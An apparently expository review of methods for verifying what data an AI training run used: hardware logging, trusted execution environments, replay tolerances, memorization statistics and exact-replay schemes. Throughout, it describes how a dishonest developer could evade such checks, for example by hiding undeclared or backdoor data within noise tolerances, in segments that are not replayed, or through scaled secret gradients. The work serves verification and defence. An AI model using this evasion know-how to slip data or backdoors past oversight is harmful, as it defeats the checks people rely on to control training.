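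If the tolerance $\epsilon$ is too small, the verifier will accuse honest provers, and if it is too large, undeclared data can pass as hardware noise. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four A40 GPUs and used the distances between repeated honest runs as a guide to the tolerance. Even a well-chosen tolerance produces false alarms. If each honest segment had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, a verifier who replayed all 18 segments of that GPT-2 run would have about a one-in-six chance of at least one false alarm. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest replaying a failed segment several more times. If the replays all lie close together and the declared checkpoint lies far from them, hardware noise is a poor explanation for the gap.

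That test could still mislead a verifier whose GPUs are a different model from the prover's. Repeated replays on the verifier's GPUs measure how much the results vary from run to run, but they don't reveal a consistent difference between the two GPU models. The replays could agree closely with one another and all be some distance from an honest checkpoint. Researchers often treat floating-point errors as independent random noise, but *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) argues that they have rarely checked this against real hardware. It would be safer to set the tolerance using honest runs on both GPU models.

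Jia and colleagues say that the verifier should calibrate the tolerance $\epsilon$ beforehand, because the right value depends on the hardware, the model, the dataset, the training settings and the time between checkpoints. They suggest the average size of a few training updates as a rough guide, though a tolerance that large could hide a whole step of undeclared training. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural network computations, sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on theoretical limits on rounding error and on errors measured in practice.

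A dishonest prover could also exploit calibration. Badash and colleagues warn that a prover might use hardware noise to hide harmful changes, and that nobody has shown that "small enough" differences are safe when someone is trying to abuse them. A prover could also choose unusually noisy software, so that even honest replays vary widely and the verifier has to accept a larger tolerance. The verifier would do better to agree on the kernels and library versions before training starts.

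## The case for recording training on the chip

A verifier needs a tolerance because a replay happens after training, often on different machines. If the original chips logged their work during training, the verifier could check the log and would have less need to repeat the work.

Supporters of on-chip records argue that the AI chip is the best place to monitor training because the data, code and weights all pass through it. Baker and colleagues compare six sources of evidence for verifying AI agreements, including network monitoring, power sensors and whistleblowers. They find that features built into the chip offer the most transparency and could leave the smallest margins of error.

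Supporters also say that hardware can protect secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that the major powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted, and that a device attached to the chip could take the inspector's place. The device would check the training in detail but release only a signed conclusion, for example that training used fewer than a set number of operations. Companies already want much of the same hardware because it protects their models from theft.

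A log kept by ordinary software is easier to fake than one kept by the chip. Liu and Sharma hash every batch and replay random training steps without special chips, and have tested this on models with up to 2 billion weights. But their practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter the program that signs the log, even though that program runs on the trainer's own computer. Secure hardware is meant to make that assumption unnecessary, but skilled attackers have sometimes defeated such hardware, and rival states may not trust it.

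### Shavit's design

Shavit proposed logging the model's weights. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it into shards of millions or billions of weights and put one on each chip, which updates its shard after every training step. The firmware would occasionally pause the chip, copy its shard to the owner's long-term storage and compute the shard's hash. It would do this at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Shavit's example rate is one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, a run on 4,000 chips would pause about 400 times a day, and the other chips might have to wait each time, so the pauses would need to be short.

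The owner would keep the copies but must not be able to change the hashes. The firmware could write the hashes to permanent memory on the chip that no other program can write to, which would suit a data centre with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip could sign each hash with its own secret key, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and pause until the server acknowledges it. To prevent the owner from installing firmware that logs nothing, the chip would accept only firmware signed by the chipmaker and reject versions that predate logging. NVIDIA has used similar firmware controls to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

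A snapshot is a list of numbers from one part of a network of unknown size. The owner would therefore have to supply a training record for every logged hash, showing how training led to the hashed weights. This would apply to small runs too, because an inspector can't tell from a single shard how large the run was. The verifier would replay parts of the record on an isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust.

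Shavit also suggests that the firmware log a hash of the data and settings when a run begins. A prover who wanted to declare false data would then have to choose that data before knowing which weights the chips would log. This approach works less well for reinforcement learning, where developers often can't know the training data in advance.

Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so the design includes inspections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. An owner who didn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove sensitive parts, such as storage drives, and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

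To select chips at random, the verifier needs a complete list of them. Shavit proposes an international register of who owns each AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient AI training, so governments could count the chips at the factory and track each one to its buyer. Inspections would also test the register, because an owner who had secretly resold a chip couldn't show it to inspectors.

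### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of a forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many chips they must inspect in each round as

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}, \qquad q = \frac{H}{aTC}\,(1-e^{-fT_m})$$

where

- $s$ is the number of chips to inspect in each round
- $p$ is the probability of detection that the verifier wants
- $q$ is the chance that inspecting one chip finds evidence
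- $H$ is the size of the run, in arithmetic operations
- $a$ is the number of operations one chip performs in a day
- $T$ is the length of the run in days
- $C$ is the number of chips the prover owns
- $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- $T_m$ is the number of days between rounds of inspection.

The run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, which is a share $H/(aTC)$ of the prover's chips. Because the snapshots are taken at random times, a chip has logged at least one after $T_m$ days with probability $1-e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying the share by this probability gives $q$. The logarithms convert $q$ into the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all miss to $1-p$, and the factor $T_m/T$ divides that number among the rounds.

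For example, a company with 100,000 H100 GPUs might carry out a training run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Shavit assumes that each GPU performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day. To finish in a year, the company needs about 4,030 GPUs, or 4.03% of its stock. With a snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, 95% of those GPUs will have logged at least one snapshot by the end of a month. Inspecting one randomly chosen GPU then has a 3.83% chance of finding evidence of the run. Inspectors need to check about 60 GPUs a year, or five a month, for a 90% chance of detecting it.

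The guarantee applies only to runs of at least $2H$ operations. A snapshot from the first $H$ operations doesn't incriminate the company, because the company could have stopped there without breaking the rule. Shavit also shows that using fewer chips for longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, and that using more chips for less time increases it.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could apply this scheme worldwide, fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a target of a 90% chance of catching any training run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. Meeting that target would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, and Shavit supposes that one inspector can do 1,000 a year, especially if owners bring the chips to a central site.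 Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

Catching smaller runs takes many more inspections. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, inspectors would have to check the company with 100,000 GPUs about 24,300 times a year.

### What a snapshot shows about the data

Shavit's firmware logs which weights were on a chip at a certain moment, but not the data used to train them. The verifier still has to find out whether the declared data produced those weights. In the one-weight example, the firmware would log 0.47, and the prover could not change that figure. But any batch with an average gradient of 3 would produce the same weight, so a false record containing such a batch would match the log as well as the true record does.

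The trusted cluster tests the declared data by replaying the declared training up to the snapshot and comparing the result with the logged shard. This comparison needs a tolerance, so the verifier will miss a small undeclared dataset that changes the weights by less than the tolerance.

More inspections would not solve this problem. Souly and colleagues gave their largest model a backdoor with 420,000 tokens, which one H100 could train on in about half a minute at Shavit's assumed speed. The chance of a snapshot during that half minute is less than one in 25,000, and an inspector would then have to pick that chip. The altered weights would appear in later snapshots, including those from chips that run the finished model for users, if the firmware covers those chips. But the prover could present the altered weights as the normal result of the last declared segment, and the verifier would again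 depend on the replay.

The snapshots still make a false record harder to construct, because the record has to agree with weights that the firmware logged at moments the prover didn't choose. Without snapshots, the prover chooses which weights to show. For instance, a prover who joined two unrelated checkpoints would have to explain any snapshot taken between them. Snapshots can also expose a second, secret run, because the prover would have no honest record to match them.

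All this applies only to chips that run the firmware. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell such work apart from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs store in different places in memory. Shavit suggested logging a copy of the running code as well, so that inspectors can later check whether the firmware copied the right part of memory.

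### Recording the data on the way in

Other designs hash the data before or during training. If trusted hardware signs a record of each batch and the weights before and after it, nobody has to repeat the arithmetic, so rounding differences between runs don't matter. The size of an undeclared dataset doesn't matter either, because any added data changes the hash. For small datasets, the case for hardware records is therefore much stronger than the case for snapshots.

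A trusted execution environment can make such records. It is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the program inside. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on proving properties of large generative models, describes an earlier system, Laminator, which runs training inside such an environment on an Intel processor. Laminator hashes the inputs and outputs, and the processor signs the hashes for the verifier.

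An attestation made only at start-up would not be enough, because it shows only that training began from a known state, and a developer might depart from the agreed procedure later (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024). Their system, *VerifiableFL*, instead signs a record of each operation during training, such as one round of updates to the model. Each record contains hashes of the input data, the code and the output. An auditor can link the records into a graph that shows how the final model was made. Guo and colleagues built the system for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. It added less than 10% to the training time of models such as GPT-2.

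A verifier could detect a single undeclared document if it had a complete chain of these records, covering every update from the starting weights to the finished model, and compared the input hashes with the declared data. The hardware must also keep other data from affecting the result. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes proofs meant to show that only the latest run of the attested operation influenced its output. These proofs are harder to produce in newer trusted execution environments, which protect an entire virtual machine, so isolating operations that way would require a separate virtual machine for each.

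A developer could also train the finished model further outside the protected environment. The new weights would have no record, so a verifier who checked the model in public use would notice. But a model kept secret could escape detection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that a trusted execution environment doesn't stop a developer from running other software on the same hardware.

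Their own proposal, FlexHEG, is designed to cover everything a chip does. It would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a much simpler "guarantee processor". In the version that Petrie and Aarne call Interlock, all data and instructions would have to go through the guarantee processor to reach the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues describe how the guarantee processor would issue signed "receipts", which could include hashes of the training data. A verifier could trace these receipts back to the random starting weights. A developer could also show that the receipts account for the full capacity of its data centre, leaving no room for a secret training run.

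This design requires less trust in the AI chip. Undeclared data can't affect the training without first entering the enclosure, where the guarantee processor would hash it. The guarantee processor could also recompute random parts of the results to check that the AI chip performs the declared operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip for this. They also want to encrypt the data that moves between chips, and estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power.

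Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is designed to count operations, so it would not necessarily catch a small undeclared dataset. The main risk it addresses is that a developer might disguise the results of earlier training as ordinary data. It could therefore admit small amounts of unexplained data, as long as the system logged how much had entered. At about four characters per token, Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens come to less than 2 megabytes, which might fit within that allowance. To enforce a strict data rule, the verifier would have to require an explanation for every input, including the program code, where a developer could hide text.

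Aguirre and Millet have built a simpler system called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found on most server motherboards. As the computer starts, the module stores hashes of the computer's firmware and important system files, which reveal any change to them. After training, the module helps produce a certificate that links the code and input data to the final weights. Aguirre and Millet say this lets others confirm that a developer fine-tuned a model on the specified data and nothing else.

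AICert would reveal even one extra document in the recorded input. But a Trusted Platform Module doesn't monitor the GPU's calculations, so the certificate's reliability depends on the software that loads the data. If that software can read a file without recording it, the certificate will omit the file. AICert also uses a virtual version of the module on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the verifier has to trust Microsoft too.

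### Readiness and chips already sold

AICert requires the fewest changes to existing hardware, since most servers already have the module and the GPU can stay as it is. But in 2024 it worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Azure, and no outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet said using it to train a model from scratch would take further development.

Trusted execution environments are already on sale, including one built into the H100, but companies developed them mainly to protect data in the cloud. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) judges that they need more research and development before governments could rely on them to verify work on AI chips, mainly because the GPU versions don't yet support work across several GPUs. That claim comes from a 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues and may be out of date, since the report also said that NVIDIA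 had suggested it would add this support in its next generation. Speed is also a problem, because trusted computing can still add substantial overhead, particularly when training deep networks on a lot of data, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

Older GPUs have no trusted execution environment, but the processor that controls them may have one. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on proving that training protected people's privacy, the protected processor holds the model and the record, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results. This approach would make many existing chips usable but give weaker evidence about small datasets. If a developer used undeclared data to alter the GPU's results in a single step, and the processor rechecked 1% of steps, it would have a 1% chance of checking that step. Rounding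 differences between the processor and the GPU might also make a small change hard to recognise.

Ansari gives Shavit's logging scheme the same rating as trusted execution environments, but considers physical inspections possible now and chip registers possible in the near term. Chips with the right security features might need only new firmware from the manufacturer. For others, Shavit suggests permanently attaching a control processor that has those features. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked these features. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them, so a developer could use them for training runs that the system would never record.

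FlexHEG could give the most complete record, but it would take the longest to introduce. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add it to leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones at the frontier sometime between about September 2030 and late 2034.

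Fitting FlexHEG to existing chips would be faster. Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace each server's network card, which already handles traffic between servers, with one that contains a guarantee processor. A network card records only the data that passes through it, so the enclosure would have to block every other route to the GPU, including any from the server's own drives. For servers already in use, Petrie and colleagues recommend work on seals and camera systems that would reveal tampering.

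## The case for statistical checks on a declared training record

A verifier could start checking training on developers' existing GPUs, without waiting for new chips or firmware. If developers keep the random seed, the training settings and the order of the data along with their checkpoints, the verifier can test whether the checkpoints fit the declared data, allowing for hardware noise.

### Proof-of-Learning

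The approach began with disputes over who owned a model. Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning so that a company could prove it had trained a model that someone else had stolen and claimed. The idea was that only the real trainer would have a history of the training run that a verifier could replay.

The trainer's proof contains checkpoints of the weights saved at regular intervals, a list of the examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier first checks that training began from random weights, using a statistical test that compares each layer's starting weights with the distribution they should come from. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and reruns the training segments with the largest movements in each pass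 through the data. It accepts the proof if every rerun ends within a set tolerance of the recorded weights.

Jia and colleagues chose to replay the segments where the weights move furthest, because honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, whereas a forger who has to connect unrelated weights needs a large jump somewhere. This is a sensible way to catch someone forging a record for a stolen model, but it is poorly suited to detecting a small undeclared dataset, which might hardly change how far the weights move in a segment. A prover could also guess which segments the verifier would replay, then train on the undeclared data in the others.

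The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular examples, but repeated requests can reveal much of the dataset. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a verifier who replays a tenth of each pass in a ten-pass run will see about 65% of it. For a language model trained in a single pass, the figure would be 10%.

Other researchers later constructed forged records that passed these checks. Replaying every segment would also take too much compute, so Choi and colleagues looked for tests that could run on all of them and pick out the few worth replaying.

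### A seed computed from the data

A forger has the most freedom when it can choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues take away both choices by computing the seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the examples, $H$ is a hash function and $\circ$ joins strings together. The prover chooses $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data again with a different seed. Public pseudorandom generators turn the seed $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The prover does not train on the last examples in that order, and the verifier uses them as a validation set, which is similar data that the model has not seen.

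Changing one letter of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A prover that has trained on one dataset therefore can't declare an edited version afterwards, because the checkpoints wouldn't fit the new order. It also can't easily design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the dataset before it knows what the weights will be when each example is used.

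Setting the training order with a seed computed from the declared dataset doesn't prevent data addition. A prover can follow the declared order exactly and train on undeclared batches in between. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. If data arrive in large instalments, though, the prover can compute a new seed for each one.

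### Signs of recent training

The next test relies on the tendency of networks to do better on examples they have just seen. Choi and colleagues define a memorization score for an example $d$ at weights $W$, and the jump in that score over segment $i$:

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[L(d', W)] - L(d, W), \qquad \Delta M(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

$D_v$ is the validation set, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Subtracting from the validation loss removes the general improvement from training.

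Suppose the average validation loss is 3.20 before a segment and 3.15 after it. The loss on a declared document falls from 3.22 to 3.05, so its score rises from −0.02 to 0.10, a jump of 0.12. If the prover had declared the document but never used it, its loss might have fallen only to 3.17, the same 0.05 drop as the validation loss, and the jump would have been zero.

The main experiments used the GPT-2 run with 124 million weights, which covered about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in slightly less than one pass. The average score for each segment was highest at the checkpoint right after it, then fell. When Choi and colleagues compared the checkpoints with a random order of the same data, the pattern disappeared. They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had published the checkpoints and the order of the data. The effect was clearer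 in larger models. It weakened late in training, when the steps were smaller, but remained clear to the end in the largest model.

A verifier can use this pattern to test the declared order. It samples examples from a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order were false, each example would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median. With 100 examples, 70 or more would exceed it by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

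Memorization scores also reveal when a record joins checkpoints from different training runs. When Choi and colleagues switched from one GPT-2 run to another halfway through a record, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data segments before the switch, and there was an obvious jump in the weights. A forger could divide that jump into small steps by adding invented checkpoints on a straight line between the two runs, and could even choose them so that the validation loss looked normal. But because training had not produced these checkpoints, they lacked the usual peaks in memorization, and the verifier needed only 1% of the data to detect this.

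### A bound on omitted data

To estimate how much declared data the prover skipped, the verifier looks for declared examples that behave as if the model had never seen them. It chooses a fraction $p$, such as 10%, and finds the value that separates the lowest 10% of jumps in the validation set from the rest. Let $F(X)$ be the share of examples in a set $X$ whose jumps fall below that value. If the prover skipped a share $\kappa$ of segment $\Pi_i$, then

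$$F(\Pi_i) = (1-\kappa)\,F_{\text{honest}}(\Pi_i) + \kappa\,F(D_v) \;\ge\; \kappa\,F(D_v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa \le \lambda = \frac{F(\Pi_i)}{F(D_v)}$$

where $F_{\text{honest}}$ is the share that honest training would have produced. For example, if 4% of the declared examples fall into the lowest tenth, $\lambda$ is 0.04/0.10, and the prover skipped at most 40% of the segment. If honest training would have put 1% of the examples there, the true figure is one third.

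Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by skipping 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Using 1% of the training data, they could consistently tell honest segments from those with even small omissions. However, the calculation assumes that the prover skipped examples at random, and $\lambda$ fell below the true share in some tests. A high $\lambda$ doesn't prove that data are missing, so the verifier would use it as a reason to replay the segment.

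### Weight changes and undeclared data

None of these tests applies to undeclared examples. But extra training usually moves the weights further, so the verifier can measure how far they moved in each segment, $\|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2$. In the one-weight example, the declared batch moves the weight by 0.02, and the undeclared fifth example increases this to 0.03. If the weight moved by about 0.02 in each neighbouring step, the verifier would have a reason to replay this step.

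Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to the first, tenth or last of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 training run. They added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The memorization test detected neither addition, but both caused a visible spike in the weight change. The verifier could then replay the suspicious segment and compare the result with the declared checkpoint.

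These were large additions. Fifty per cent of a segment is about 246 million tokens, and five per cent is about 25 million, nearly 60 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed to insert a backdoor. The GitHub data were probably easier to detect because training on code moves the weights in different directions from training on ordinary web text. A prover who added more web text would be harder to catch.

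A prover could hide the spike by skipping as much declared data as it added, but the test for omitted data might then expose it. It could also add data to every segment so that none stood out, so Choi and colleagues have the verifier replay some segments at random to learn how far the weights should move. They did not test a prover who secretly makes smaller training steps to shrink the change. They admit that their defences would miss "a modest amount of data within a small number of segments", and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

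The method takes little computation. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on 1% of the declared examples at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples from the validation set and the rest of the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same example, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.3% of the computation used for training. This excludes replays. One segment of the GPT-2 run is 5.6% of the training, so replaying just two would take far more computation than all the other tests.

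Later experiments support Choi and colleagues' caution. Liu and Sharma inserted undeclared text into a training run and found that the statistical tests could not reliably detect it. Their own system, which replays a random 1% of updates, detected nearly every addition that was, by earlier estimates, large enough to plant a backdoor. It lengthened the training of a 2-billion-weight model by up to 19%. However, they spread the inserted text evenly over the run, which gave the replays many chances to find it.

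Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a verifier could check a training run using only summary statistics, such as the size of the gradient at each step. The verifier trains its own reference model and builds a program to judge whether the submitted statistics are genuine. The program could detect strong tampering that affected every gradient. But when a forger copied statistics from a genuine run, none of the statistical detectors could identify the forgery, and only replay exposed it. In tests on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, the full system wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly to train the reference model, so it would require far too much compute for a frontier model.

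### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Better replays might let the verifier use a smaller tolerance. *OVIG* describes a system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to its checkpoints, and a committee then replays randomly chosen intervals, possibly on a different kind of GPU. The committee runs the same batch through the replayed model and the declared model and compares the gradients, whereas Jia and colleagues would compare the weights.

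Two errors of equal size in the weights can affect the model very differently. A small error $\delta W$ changes the gradient by roughly $H\,\delta W$, where $H$ is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An error in a direction that matters for the task therefore changes the gradient more.

The committee also sorts the differences for individual weights and checks them at a series of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to one weight. Suppose a gradient has 100 entries and honest replays change each one by 0.001, for a Euclidean distance of 0.01. A cheat who changes a single entry by 0.01 produces the same distance, but the largest difference is ten times the honest maximum. The researchers set the limit at each percentile to three times the value from honest runs, so this cheat would fail at the 100th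 percentile.

The researchers calibrated the limits on ten kinds of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The models were Qwen3-4B (a language model with 4 billion weights), BERT-large (a text classifier), ResNet-152 (an image classifier) and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (an image generator). Even without the threefold margin, limits calibrated on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the margin, the highest rate of wrongful rejection was 1.1%, which occurred when the researchers calibrated the limits on one dataset and used them on another.

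The system caught every example of four simple kinds of cheating in the intervals that the committee replayed. In one kind, the provider changed a single token of the input to Qwen3-4B, and the gradient differences were typically about 700 times the limit.

A harder test came close to data addition. The provider knew the limits and trained with the gradient

$$g_{\text{secret}} = g_{\text{declared}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{target}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

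where $g_{\text{target}}$ came from an undeclared batch designed to change particular answers. This $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the bound on omitted data, sets the strength of the undeclared batch. With no check, the attack changed 86% of the target answers in Qwen3-4B. When the committee checked single steps, the provider had to reduce $\lambda$ to about one millionth to pass, and no answers changed.

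The same attack still changed 86% of the answers when the provider had to pass only a memorization test based on Choi and colleagues' work. That comparison is a little unfair because it left out their test of weight changes, and they had already reported that memorization can't reveal added data. The comparison with Jia and colleagues' method, which measures the distance between weights, is more informative. On Qwen3-4B, that method stopped the attack in single-step replays, but the attack succeeded every time in 2,000-step replays. Comparing gradients stopped it at both lengths.

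Longer intervals also save storage. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the stored evidence from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. With a committee of five replaying 5% of the intervals, the whole system added 14.3% to the computation.

These are the strongest results for replay on different hardware, but they come from fine-tuning. The cost estimate covers training one part of Qwen3-4B, about 25 million weights, with a simple optimizer. Chang and colleagues saw rapid drift when they trained language models from scratch, and limits wide enough to allow for it might let through much more undeclared data. *OVIG* also does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, and it assumes that most of the committee is honest and that providers want to avoid losing a deposit.

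### Spot checks by one trusted processor

A verifier can also check steps during training. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a protected processor recomputes a random sample of the gradients submitted by an ordinary GPU. It selects each gradient secretly, and only after the GPU has submitted it. Both sides have to trust the processor, but not the GPU or its firmware.

The researchers built the system to verify differential privacy, a method that limits the effect of any one person's data by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. A company might skip these steps to get a better model. If the processor checks each step with probability $p$, the chance that it catches at least one of $m$ clearly false gradients is

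$$1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p$ at 10%, it has a 99.5% chance of catching a company that cheats in 50 steps, but only a 10% chance if the company cheats in one.

A prover could instead cheat by making many changes, each small enough to pass as rounding error. The processor therefore keeps a running total of the differences and stops the run if the total becomes too large. If one difference is unusually large, the processor repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers to see whether rounding could explain it, and it accepts only a limited number of such cases. For GPT-2, the researchers calculate that a prover has at most a 5% chance of getting away with small changes equivalent to more than about 9.5 fully forged steps. This is a useful improvement on a fixed tolerance, which a prover could exploit at every step without getting any closer to a limit.

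Checking 10% of steps made fine-tuning versions of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa take 4.4% to 14.9% longer. Training entirely inside the protected processor would have taken at least eight times as long as training on the GPU. The designers aimed to stop at most one in a thousand honest runs, but they tested this on only one new run after setting the limits.

The system might not work as well for undeclared data. It tolerates up to 50 forged steps because, in most tests, that few steps improved the model by less than one percentage point. But a backdoor can be harmful without improving a model's average score, and 250 documents could fit into a handful of steps. The system would also be hard to scale, because the tests used a 64-core machine to check one GPU, and a training run on thousands of GPUs would presumably need thousands of such machines.

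### Membership inference

If the verifier suspects that a prover trained on a particular document, it can test the finished model with membership inference. This estimates whether an example was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Good prediction alone is weak evidence, since the document may be easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. Stronger methods train many reference models, some with the document and some without, and check which group the suspect model resembles more.

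The verifier has to supply the candidate, such as a novel, a set of exam questions or a manual for making a weapon, so it can't use this method to search for unknown data.

Even with a candidate, the results for large language models have been poor. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest methods to models of GPT-2's design with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The method worked better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random training document than to a random outside one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods that save compute by not training reference models did little better than chance.

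The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) found that membership inference had limited success on pretrained language models but worked markedly better on fine-tuned ones. The method could therefore help a verifier who suspects that a developer secretly fine-tuned a model on a known dataset.

Newer methods haven't removed the problem of false accusations. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that one recent method reached an AUC of only 0.62 on two ordinary classifiers, one trained on shopping records and the other on small images. Another method, set to wrongly flag just 0.1% of examples from outside the training data, identified only 0.43% of the training examples for the first classifier and 1.14% for the second. When the classifiers had differential privacy, both methods did little or no better than guessing.

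Unlike someone who sees only the finished model, a verifier with the full training record can measure a suspected document's memorization score at every checkpoint and look for a sudden jump before later training makes the effect fade. The verifier can also test a whole collection at once, so that weak evidence from many documents adds up, as it does in Choi and colleagues' test of the data order. Choi and colleagues did not test either idea on undeclared documents, and the prover could defeat both by training on those documents early in a segment, if the effect faded before the next checkpoint.

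## The case for making training exactly repeatable

Statistical checks have to allow for hardware noise, and the effect of a small undeclared dataset can fall within that allowance. Making training exactly repeatable would remove the noise. An honest replay would then always end at exactly the declared weights, so the verifier could compare two hashes and would need no tolerance. In the one-weight example, an undeclared example that moved the weight from 0.48 to 0.4799999 would be as easy to detect as one that moved it to 0.47, because either change would give an unrelated hash. Undeclared data could go undetected only if rounding erased its effect on every weight, in which case it would not have changed the model.

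Training records would also be harder to forge. Srivastava and colleagues point to earlier attacks that forged Proof-of-Learning records by exploiting hardware noise. With exact replays, a prover who declared a false dataset would have to find one that reproduced every weight to the last digit.

Deterministic settings alone don't give exact replays when the verifier has a different model of GPU from the prover's.

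### Recording the doubtful roundings

Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects tampering. An auditor repeats the training on its own GPUs. If the results differ, a judge who can run only a small part of the computation decides who is right.

Changing the order of addition first affects the last digits of a result. The trainer and the auditor therefore calculate each layer in 64-bit numbers and round its output to 32 bits before passing it on, both in the forward pass and when computing gradients. Rounding usually removes the difference between the two GPUs' results, but it fails when a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose both sides round to two decimal places, and the trainer's GPU gives 0.12499 where the auditor's gives 0.12501. The trainer rounds to 0.12 and the auditor to 0.13, and the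 two runs diverge from then on.

To prevent this, the trainer logs whether it rounded each result near a halfway point up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. In the example, the trainer logs "down", so the auditor changes 0.13 to 0.12.

Always copying the trainer's rounding direction would cause errors. If the trainer had 0.12001 and the auditor 0.11999, both should round to 0.12, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 0.11. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" for results close to their rounded value. The method works only if the two GPUs' results for the same calculation never differ by more than a certain amount, which the researchers estimated by experiment.

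The trainer also hashes the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree at the end. The auditor builds a second tree from its own run. If the two roots match, so does every checkpoint. If they don't, the trainer and the auditor compare hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, it takes ten rounds to find the first one that differs. The judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

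Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the three GPU models that had given different results even with deterministic settings. They trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 passes through 50,000 small images, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. When they rounded without using the log, the runs still diverged.

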